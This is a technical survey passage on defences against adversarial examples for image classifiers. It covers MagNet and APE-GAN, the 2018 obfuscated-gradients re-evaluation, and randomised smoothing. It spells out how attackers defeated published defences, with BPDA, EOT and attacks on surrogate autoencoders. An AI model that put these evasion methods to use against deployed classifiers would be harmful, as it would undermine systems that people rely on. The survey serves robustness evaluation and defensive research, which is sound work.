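Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, split adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10 images into a part along the image manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder that compressed each image to 128 numbers. The part along the manifold had about 18 per cent of the perturbation's total length and produced 4 per cent of its effect on the classifier's scores. A random perturbation would have about 20 per cent of its length along a 128-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional image space (the square root of 128/3,072), so the 18 per cent is close to what chance would give.

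Strong compression also damages the picture. Shamir and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 reconstructions were an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the originals, while an adversarial perturbation needed an L2 norm of only about 0.3. (Their mean squared error implies a distance nearer 0.55, which still exceeds the perturbation.) An autoencoder that compresses less preserves the picture better but lets more of the perturbation through, and MagNet's autoencoders hardly compressed their inputs at all.

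### Detectors, a reformer and a random choice

MagNet first runs its detectors. One kind measures the reconstruction error $\|x-ae(x)\|_p$, where $p$ is 1 or 2, and rejects the input if it exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set each threshold on clean images to allow a fixed rate of false alarms, such as 0.1 per cent on MNIST.

A second kind of detector, which MagNet used only on CIFAR-10, compares the classifier's predictions on the input and on its reconstruction. It resembles feature squeezing's detector, but uses an autoencoder instead of a squeezer and the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the L1 distance. The divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. To keep very confident predictions from hiding a difference, the detector divides the classifier's raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before converting them to probabilities.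 Suppose there are only two classes, and the first scores 20 points higher than the second on the input and 10 points higher on the reconstruction. Without the division, the first class has a probability of almost exactly 1 in both cases. After division by 10, its probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73.

An input that passes every detector goes to the reformer, an autoencoder whose output replaces the image before classification. The two stages should complement each other because inputs far from the manifold have large reconstruction errors, which the detectors can catch, and inputs close to it need only a small correction from the reformer.

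Meng and Chen did not expect MagNet to withstand a white-box attacker. They reasoned that the reformer and the classifier together form another classifier, and that any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, which an attacker who knows all the parameters can find in the usual way. They confirmed this by running the CW attack through the reformer, and all the resulting examples fooled the combined classifier.

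They therefore borrowed an idea from cryptography, where security rests on a secret key. Their grey-box attacker knows the classifier and the defence's structure, training data and training procedure, but not the defence's parameters, which serve as the key. To make the key hard to guess, they trained eight autoencoders with a loss that favoured differences from their average output, and MagNet picked one at random as the reformer.

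### The accuracy figures

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against attackers who computed their examples on the bare classifier.

| Input | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.4% | 99.1% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| CW, L2 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| CW, L-infinity | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
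| CW, L0 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

The figures for attacked images count a rejection as a correct decision, so MagNet could score higher on some adversarial examples than on clean images. Some of the other tests were very easy. The FGSM tests on MNIST used perturbation budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, compared with the usual 0.3, and the undefended classifier got at least 91 per cent of those images right.

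MagNet did less well in later tests against the same kind of uninformed attacker. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, varied the CW attack's margin κ. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's accuracy fell from 80 per cent at κ = 0 to 48 per cent at κ = 20, then rose to 97 per cent at κ = 80. Meng and Chen had noticed a similar dip, where examples are too strong for the reformer to correct but not yet unusual enough for the detectors to catch, but accuracy in their tests had stayed above 80 per cent. The EAD variant reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 10 per cent at κ = 15.

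For the grey-box test, Meng and Chen removed the detectors, because the CW attack could not handle them, and built adversarial CIFAR-10 examples against one autoencoder at a time with κ = 0. Accuracy was essentially zero if the reformer was that autoencoder and between 90 and 94 per cent if it was any of the other seven. When the reformer was chosen at random, accuracy was about 81 per cent, which is seven eighths of the higher figure. Eight autoencoders are very few to choose from, and this attacker had prepared for only one. Meng and Chen wrote that an attacker would have to fool every autoencoder in the collection, but they did not test how hard that would be.

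### An attack built on copies

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did a version of that test. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that played the defender's part, and searched for an image that would get past all 32. Writing $R_j$ for their reformers, $D_j$ for the scores of their detectors and $\tau_j$ for the thresholds, they minimised

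$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big)+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ reaches its minimum when the classifier scores the target class at least 1 higher than any other class on the reformed image. The last sum is zero when no detector flags the image. The attackers set their own detectors to flag 1 per cent of clean images, compared with 0.1 per cent for the defender's, so that an image that passed the stricter detectors would have some margin against the defender's. They then submitted the resulting images to the defender's MagNet, whose parameters the attack had never used.

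They also tested APE-GAN (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017), a related defence built from a generative adversarial network. It trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. Shen and colleagues fed the generator FGSM examples. The generator's loss combined the squared pixel error against the clean original with a term that fell when the discriminator took the output for a clean image. Shen and colleagues reported that APE-GAN cut the classifier's error rate on L2 CW examples from 100 to 30.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and to 1.5 per cent on MNIST. Those examples were already fragile, because rounding to the usual 256 levels seriously degraded them, and Shen and colleagues had to store them as floating-point numbers.

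Carlini and Wagner assumed knowledge of APE-GAN's generator, so they needed no copies of it and ran their standard attack through the generator and the classifier together.

| Defence | Dataset | Success | L2 change, no defence | L2 change, defended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
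| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

These attacks are targeted, each at a randomly chosen wrong class. The CIFAR-10 perturbation that beat MagNet has about a quarter of the L2 norm of one that changes every value by 8/255. Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection, probably because autoencoders trained on the same data for the same task have similar weaknesses. APE-GAN sometimes increased the distortion, producing "cleaned" images about a third further from the originals than the adversarial examples were. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which project inputs using other generative models, came under similar attacks in 2018.

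### Misclassified images on the manifold

A perfect projector would leave unchanged any input already on the manifold, but classifiers can misclassify those inputs too. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a network that classified points as lying on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

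Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this task any model with a small constant error rate must have errors close to most points. With an error rate of 1 per cent in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. This result probably does not carry over to photographs. The search found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 class has only 10 to 20. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of images but lay an average of 6.59 away, whereas a real network with a 0.7 per cent error rate had errors at 1.3.

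On-manifold adversarial examples exist for image classifiers, but they are harder to find. Stutz and colleagues searched for them by changing the internal code of a generative model instead of the pixels. The resulting images had meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These examples became rarer, along with ordinary test errors, as the classifier's training set grew, so more training data may be a better remedy for them than any filter.

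Shamir and colleagues found that attacks confined to their approximate manifold needed 3.6 times the usual L2 distance on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. The changes were visible in the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For example, one attack turned a plane into a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings. The changes to ImageNet pictures were still too small to notice, so a defender can't rely on people spotting them in larger images.

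Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that the threat is more serious. The accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model fell to 50 per cent under an ordinary pixel attack, but to 8.5 per cent when they searched over a generative model's codes. That comparison is uneven, because the second attack had no limit on the change in pixels. In a fairer test on an ordinary model, they compared two attacks with the same L2 budget. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent under attacks along the 500 directions in which the training images vary most, and to 22 per cent along the 500 in which they vary least. However, a flat space of 500 dimensions contains many images that nobody would take for photographs, so "on-manifold" describes the first of these attacks only loosely.

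These errors probably do not explain MagNet's failure. If MagNet had projected onto a surface even roughly like the one Shamir and colleagues used, Carlini and Wagner should have needed roughly six times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10, but they needed only one and a half times. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and autoencoders differed, but it suggests that the attack exploited a poor projector.

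Defenders have since turned to diffusion models as better projectors. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) instead adds random noise mostly along the manifold, in the directions in which neighbouring images vary. Attackers also use the manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) pulls a perturbation towards the manifold during the attack so that the perturbation transfers better to unknown models. It approximates the projection with resizing and bit-depth reduction, which take little compute.

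## The 2018 re-evaluation: attacks that compute through the transformation

By early 2018, many researchers who proposed defences were testing them against white-box attackers and still reporting high accuracy. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine of these defences, from papers accepted at ICLR that year. Seven of the nine relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, using only the kind of attack each defence was claimed to withstand. Their attacker knew the classifier and the defence, including how the defence drew its random numbers, but not the numbers themselves. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the stronger of them kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 to each input value.

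Four of the seven clean the image before classification:

- Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations, from cropping to rebuilding the image out of clean patches.
- Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized the image by a random amount and padded it with a random border.
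- Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, moved each pixel towards a more probable value.
- Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the image with the closest one that a generative network could produce.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original paper | After the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
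| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 92–99% | 55% |

The original figures come from attackers with different amounts of knowledge, so the size of the drop says little about which defence was best.

### Missing, noisy and useless gradients

When a gradient attack fails, either there is no adversarial example within the budget or the gradient did not lead to one. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for the second case when it follows from the design of the defence, and they found three causes:

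- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. If each of 200 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than a billionth of it is left at the end.

They also list some warning signs. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or an attacker without access to the model may beat one with full access. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The success rate may fail to rise when the perturbation limit is raised, or fail to reach 100 per cent when the limit is removed.

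### BPDA and EOT

Suppose the defended system computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the transformation and *f* the classifier. A transformation that preserves the picture has *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, so its derivative should be close to that of the identity function, which is 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, uses this to fill in a missing gradient. The attacker puts the image $\hat{x}$ through the real transformation, then takes the classifier's gradient at the result:

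$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_v f(v)\big|_{v=g(\hat{x})}$$

If the identity is a poor match, the attacker can use the gradient of any other smooth function that resembles *g*.

For example, suppose the image is a single value *x*. The defence rounds it to one decimal place to give *v*, and the classifier outputs the attacker's class if *v*² is above 0.5. The attacker starts at *x* = 0.62, which rounds to 0.6 and scores 0.36. Raising *x* to 0.63 doesn't change the score, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary attack stops at once. If the attacker replaces the rounding with the identity when computing the gradient, the result is the gradient of *v*² at 0.6, which is 1.2. This is positive, so the attacker raises *x*. Three steps of 0.05 take *x* to 0.67, 0.72 and 0.77, which round to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 and score 0.49, 0.49 and 0.64, so the attack succeeds on the third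 step.

The stand-in replaces the rounding only when the attacker computes the gradient. An attacker who ignored the rounding would have stopped at 0.72, whose square is 0.52, but the real system would have rounded 0.72 back to 0.7. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem with PixelDefend, where replacing the transformation in both the forward and backward passes did not work at all.

Random defences need a different tool. If the defence draws a transformation *t* from a distribution *T*, a perturbation computed for one draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over *n* draws:

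$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker can combine the two methods when a transformation is both random and impossible to differentiate.

### Five transformations on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues took three of their transformations from earlier work. One cuts 30 random 90×90 crops from a 224×224 image, enlarges them and averages the predictions. Another rounds colours to 3 bits, as in feature squeezing.

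The third is JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, explain how it can remove a perturbation. JPEG splits each channel of the image into 8×8 blocks and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, using larger steps for the fine patterns because people notice them less. A perturbation disappears if the amounts round to the same levels with and without it. Zhang and Gao calculate that changing every pixel by up to ε can shift an amount by up to 8ε, so a change of 8 brightness levels can shift it by 64. Because coarse patterns are rounded in smaller steps, a perturbation made of them should survive much better than one made of fine patterns.

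The other two were new as defences. Total variance minimisation throws away about half of the pixels at random and looks for the smoothest image *z* that agrees with the rest:

$$\min_z \; \|M\odot(z-x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

*M* is 1 for pixels that are kept and 0 for the others, and TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5×5 patches of clean photographs. For each part of the image, it finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million and picks one at random, so the result contains no pixels from the attacker.

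Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be both random and hard to differentiate, which favoured the last two. They never tested an attacker who knew the transformation, but their results already depended on what the attacker knew. They retrained a classifier on quilted images and attacked it with changes whose L2 length was 6 per cent of the image's. Its accuracy was 64 to 66 per cent when the attacker computed the changes on the original classifier, but 31 to 40 per cent when the attacker used the retrained classifier, still without the quilting.

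Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against colour rounding and JPEG, and both together against the other two. At the smallest budget in the original paper, a change of 1 per cent, accuracy under the strongest defence fell to zero and the model put every image in the class the attacker had chosen. (Their text gives the root-mean-square change as 0.05 per value, but their summary table gives 0.005. The larger figure can't be right, because 1 per cent of an image with values up to 1 is at most 0.01.) These results refute the argument that randomness and missing gradients would stop an attacker who knew the defence. They don't contradict the grey-box figures of Guo and colleagues, who suggested to Athalye and colleagues that the defence might work better if the attacker did not know the exact quilting process.

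### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues enlarged a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330 and placed it at random on a black 331×331 background, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The Inception-v3 network still correctly classified 97.3 per cent of the clean images it had got right without the defence. Combined with adversarial training, the method came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition.

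Xie and colleagues' strongest attacker looked for a perturbation that worked on 21 fixed combinations of size and position. Accuracy was 62.9 per cent under the CW attack and 32.8 per cent under FGSM. FGSM, a one-step attack, reduced accuracy more than the iterative CW attack, which is one of the warning signs, although FGSM may have made larger changes. Xie and colleagues wrote that attacking all 12,528 patterns at once was "computationally impossible".

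EOT does not need all the possible patterns, since a small random sample at each step gives a usable estimate of the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns. By drawing new patterns at each step, they reduced accuracy to zero with a perturbation budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the system misclassified the image all ten times it was tested.

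### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Like MagNet, both defences project the image onto a learned manifold, but they use a long search instead of one pass through an autoencoder. PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value from the values before it. PixelDefend goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 levels of the original.

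Song and colleagues tried to attack the complete system. They wrote out the whole process as one deep network and ran an iterative attack through it, but the gradients vanished. After about ten hours of computation for 100 images, the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. They took this as one sign that such examples were hard to find, but an attack that leaves the images unchanged doesn't test the defence. They also promised to release their code and invited others to attack the defence.

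BPDA avoids the long computation because the attacker runs PixelDefend forwards but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. This attack reduced the accuracy of a normally trained classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9 per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Song and colleagues had reported 70 per cent for PixelDefend combined with a simple form of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a stronger form of adversarial training and found that adding PixelDefend did not increase robustness.

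Defense-GAN starts from a generator *G*, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z* into an image and has learned from clean images only. For each input, the defence searches for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

with 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, and passes *G*(*z*\*) to the classifier.

The original results contain two of the warning signs. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM lowered accuracy more when it used a substitute network (to 88 to 94 per cent) than when it had full access (to 96 to 99 per cent). The CW attack left accuracy at 92 to 99 per cent even with no limit on the size of the change.

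In the first of two attacks on Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues searched over *z* for an image *G*(*z*) that was close to the original but that the classifier got wrong. The search succeeded every time, though the changes were about 46 per cent larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect projector would leave these images unchanged, but Defense-GAN's gradient descent often ended at a different image, which the classifier then got right.

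The second attack applied BPDA to the unmodified defence and fooled it 45 per cent of the time. It allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 4.0, whereas fooling the undefended classifier took 1.45 on average. The remaining 55 per cent accuracy was only an upper limit on Defense-GAN's robustness, and part of it came from errors in the projection.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017; revised 2019) closed most of the gap. Its attack searched over *z* as the first attack had, but used EOT to find images that the classifier still got wrong after random noise was added. The noise probably made up for the projector's errors. Accuracy fell to 3 per cent under the same budget, and to 5 per cent with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended.

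### Why training for the transformation removes the protection

The random defences were weaker than even the 2018 attacks suggested. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attacks without EOT, using one random draw per step. Against Guo and colleagues' defence, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 1,000 gradient computations, where the original had used 30,000. Random resizing and padding failed on every image after 200 gradient computations. An iterative attack makes a new draw at each step, so many small steps average over the randomness even without EOT.

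A defender could respond with more randomness, but classifiers make more mistakes on heavily altered images. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on such images until it can cope. Gao and colleagues argue that this also takes away the protection. If a classifier *F* has become fully invariant to the transformation, then

$$F(t(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and } x$$

and the defended system is the same function as the undefended one, with the same adversarial examples.

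They consider two equally common classes, whose inputs follow normal distributions with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier takes the sign of the input. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, which shifts the data as well as spreading them out. The figures below follow from their formulas if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5.

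| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, same classifier | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, retrained classifier | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the noise helps at first but the benefit disappears as the classifier recovers its accuracy. The second-to-last column shows that the defence never gets more inputs right under attack than no defence at all. The shift moves one class away from the boundary but makes the classifier get half of the other class wrong, and the robustness measure excludes those errors.

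Their experiments on photographs mostly show the same pattern. They tested BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen transformations in a row, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With up to six transformations, training on the altered images raised accuracy above 90 per cent, but it also raised the attacker's success rate to nearly 100 per cent. With strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost never worked before this training but worked much more often afterwards.

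The evidence on noise is mixed, though. On ImageNet classifiers built for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient computations succeeded only 40 per cent of the time with EOT and 35 per cent without. A longer attack might do better, but training with noise can also move a classifier's boundaries to safer places. The two-class example cannot show this effect because its best boundary stays at zero. Gao and colleagues accept that randomised smoothing, which uses noise to prove how far an input can be changed without changing the prediction, remains sound.

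The 2018 re-evaluation did not cover trojans, but the argument seems to apply even more strongly to them, because an attacker who controls training can train the model for invariance without waiting for the defender to do so.

### Rules for testing a defence

Athalye and colleagues advised defenders to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, to make testable claims, and to attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. They also rejected limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collected similar advice for authors and reviewers.

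Researchers took up the advice, but their defences did not get much stronger. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten some earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Their main recommendations were:

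- Start with plain gradient descent and add complications only when it fails.
- Attack the whole system, including any transformation of the input, and look for the one or two parts on which the defence depends.
- Choose a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. Otherwise even a perfect search can end at an image that the classifier gets right.
- Try several search methods, including some that use no gradients.
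- Use a strong adaptive attack when combining a defence with adversarial training.

One of the nine defences from 2018 recoded each pixel value as a string of zeros and ones. After adversarial training with an attack developed alongside it, its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80 per cent. BPDA reduced this to 30 per cent, well below what adversarial training achieved without the recoding.

Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so testing cannot be fully automated. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits their guidelines with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that gain attention. The central demand, that defences be tested against adaptive attacks, remains in NIST's 2025 taxonomy and in the criteria for detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far set out in 2026.

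## Randomised smoothing: voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the class with the most votes. It is an input transformation, like the defences that failed in 2018, but its robustness can be proved. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to calculate a certified radius from the winning class's share of the votes. No change to the image within that L2 distance can alter the prediction.

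### From votes to a radius

Any classifier *f* can serve as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* is most likely to output when the image carries Gaussian noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big], \quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same answer for every changed image $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

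$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 3.09 at 0.999. Since $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, a simpler bound, $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, holds whenever $p_A$ exceeds one half. This bound is much smaller than the full formula's when the other votes are split among several classes. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.6 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simpler one gives 0.13.

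### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and fix a perturbation δ. The noisy copies of *x* form a cloud around *x*, and the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form an identical cloud around $x+\delta$. The defender knows that *f* labels a share $p_A$ of the first cloud as A, and needs to show that *f* labels more than half of the second cloud as A.

The two clouds overlap, so *f* cannot treat them completely differently. The worst possible *f* would use up its share of A on points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. How common a point is in one cloud relative to the other depends only on its position along the direction of δ, so those points are the ones that lie furthest back, away from $x+\delta$. The worst *f* therefore cuts the space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and labels everything behind the boundary as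 A. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, makes this step exact.)

Now only distances along δ matter. The boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from *x*, because that leaves a share $p_A$ of the first cloud behind it. The second cloud sits $\|\delta\|_2$ further forward, so the share of it that stays behind the boundary is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

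Class A's guaranteed share of the votes is more than half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, with σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, the limit is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least 61 per cent of the votes, but one of length 0.7 could reduce its share to 45 per cent. With more than two classes, the same argument also gives an upper bound on the runner-up's share. This equals the lower bound on class A's share when $\|\delta\|_2$ = *R*, the radius in the full formula.

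*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a second way to derive the same radius. For any base classifier, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance the image moves. The image must therefore move at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ before this value falls to zero and class A loses its majority.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone are not enough to certify a larger radius, since *f* could be the worst-case half-space. A particular network's prediction may stay the same well beyond the certified radius. They constructed a classifier whose smoothed prediction never changes, although the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

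### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds however the attacker found δ, even if the attacker knows the base classifier, the noise level and the voting procedure, and has unlimited computing power. *RRISE* (2026) states that it holds for any perturbation within the radius, "no matter its source". BPDA and EOT can help to find only harmful changes longer than *R*, because none exist within *R*. The proof also assumes nothing about *f*, so it covers a trojan model too, as long as the trigger changes the image by less than *R*.

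The certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, or that it stays the same beyond *R*. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius *r*, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*.

The defender sees only the received image, but doesn't need the original to use the certificate, because distance is symmetric. If the received image has a certified radius of 1 and the original lies within that distance, both get the same label.

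### Counting the votes

For a neural network nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their prediction algorithm classifies *n* noisy copies of the input and tests whether the leading class's lead over the runner-up is statistically significant. If it is, the algorithm returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than the true output of *g* is at most α.

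The certification algorithm works in four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, to guess the top class.
2. Classify a much larger fresh set, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with confidence 1 − α. The usual α of 0.001 gives 99.9 per cent.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

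An attacker can exploit the option to abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than *R* may bring the vote close to a tie, so that the prediction algorithm often abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. Without an attack, on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the algorithm abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000.

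The best possible outcome is a unanimous vote. If the true probability is *p*, then *n* votes out of *n* occur with probability $p^n$, so the lower bound on $p_A$ is the value at which $p^n$ = 0.001, or $0.001^{1/n}$. This gives the largest radius that a given number of votes can certify:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on $p_A$ | *R* | *R* for σ = 0.01 | *R* for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.015 | 0.75 |
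| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.025 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.032 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.038 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 0.043 | 2.17 |

The radius saturates because the tails of the bell curve are thin. Each tenfold increase in unanimous votes moves the lower bound closer to 1, but adds less to *R* than the previous one. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. In most cases the copies do not all agree, and if 80 per cent of 100,000 agree, *R* is only about 0.41 for σ = 0.5.

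The settings in the first row with σ = 0.01 certify very little, because a radius of 0.015 only covers a change of one brightness level, out of 255, to 14 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Noise that weak may still disrupt some attacks, but the proof doesn't guarantee this, so the noise is then an ordinary untested transformation. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the maximum certified radius is 1.91, slightly more than 1.74, the L2 length of a change of 8/255 to every value.

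### Why the base classifier has to cope with noise

Since more votes help so little, the only way to certify large radii is to raise σ, which makes the images harder to recognise. Noise with σ = 0.5 adds a perturbation with an L2 length of about 28 to a CIFAR-10 image, roughly fifteen times the largest radius it can certify. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random perturbation as drowning out the small adversarial one, but it also obscures much of the picture. Their smoothed ImageNet classifiers had a clean accuracy of 67 per cent at σ = 0.25, 57 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 44 per cent at σ = 1.

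A classifier trained only on clean images does far worse, because almost no noisy copy lies near the images it learned from. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied smoothing with σ = 0.25 to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The proof still held, but the smoothed classifier got only 12 per cent of images right, and only 4 per cent with a certified radius of 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues solved this by adding Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images. Better performance under noise raises $p_A$ and so enlarges the radius, which is why Gao and colleagues' argument that training for a random transformation removes its protection does not apply here. A useful classifier also cannot become completely invariant to this noise. Gaussian noise can move an image anywhere in input space, so a classifier that never changed its answer under noise would have to give the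 same answer practically everywhere.

Training on noise requires a new classifier, which gives up one of the main attractions of an input transformation, that it works with an existing one. Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser *D*, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of an existing classifier. The base classifier is then $f(D(x+\varepsilon))$, and the theorem applies to the combination. The denoiser's task is easier than that of MagNet's autoencoders because it only has to remove noise that the defender added from a known distribution, and doesn't have to recognise or undo the attacker's changes. Salman and colleagues describe their method as the first input transformation defence with a provable guarantee.

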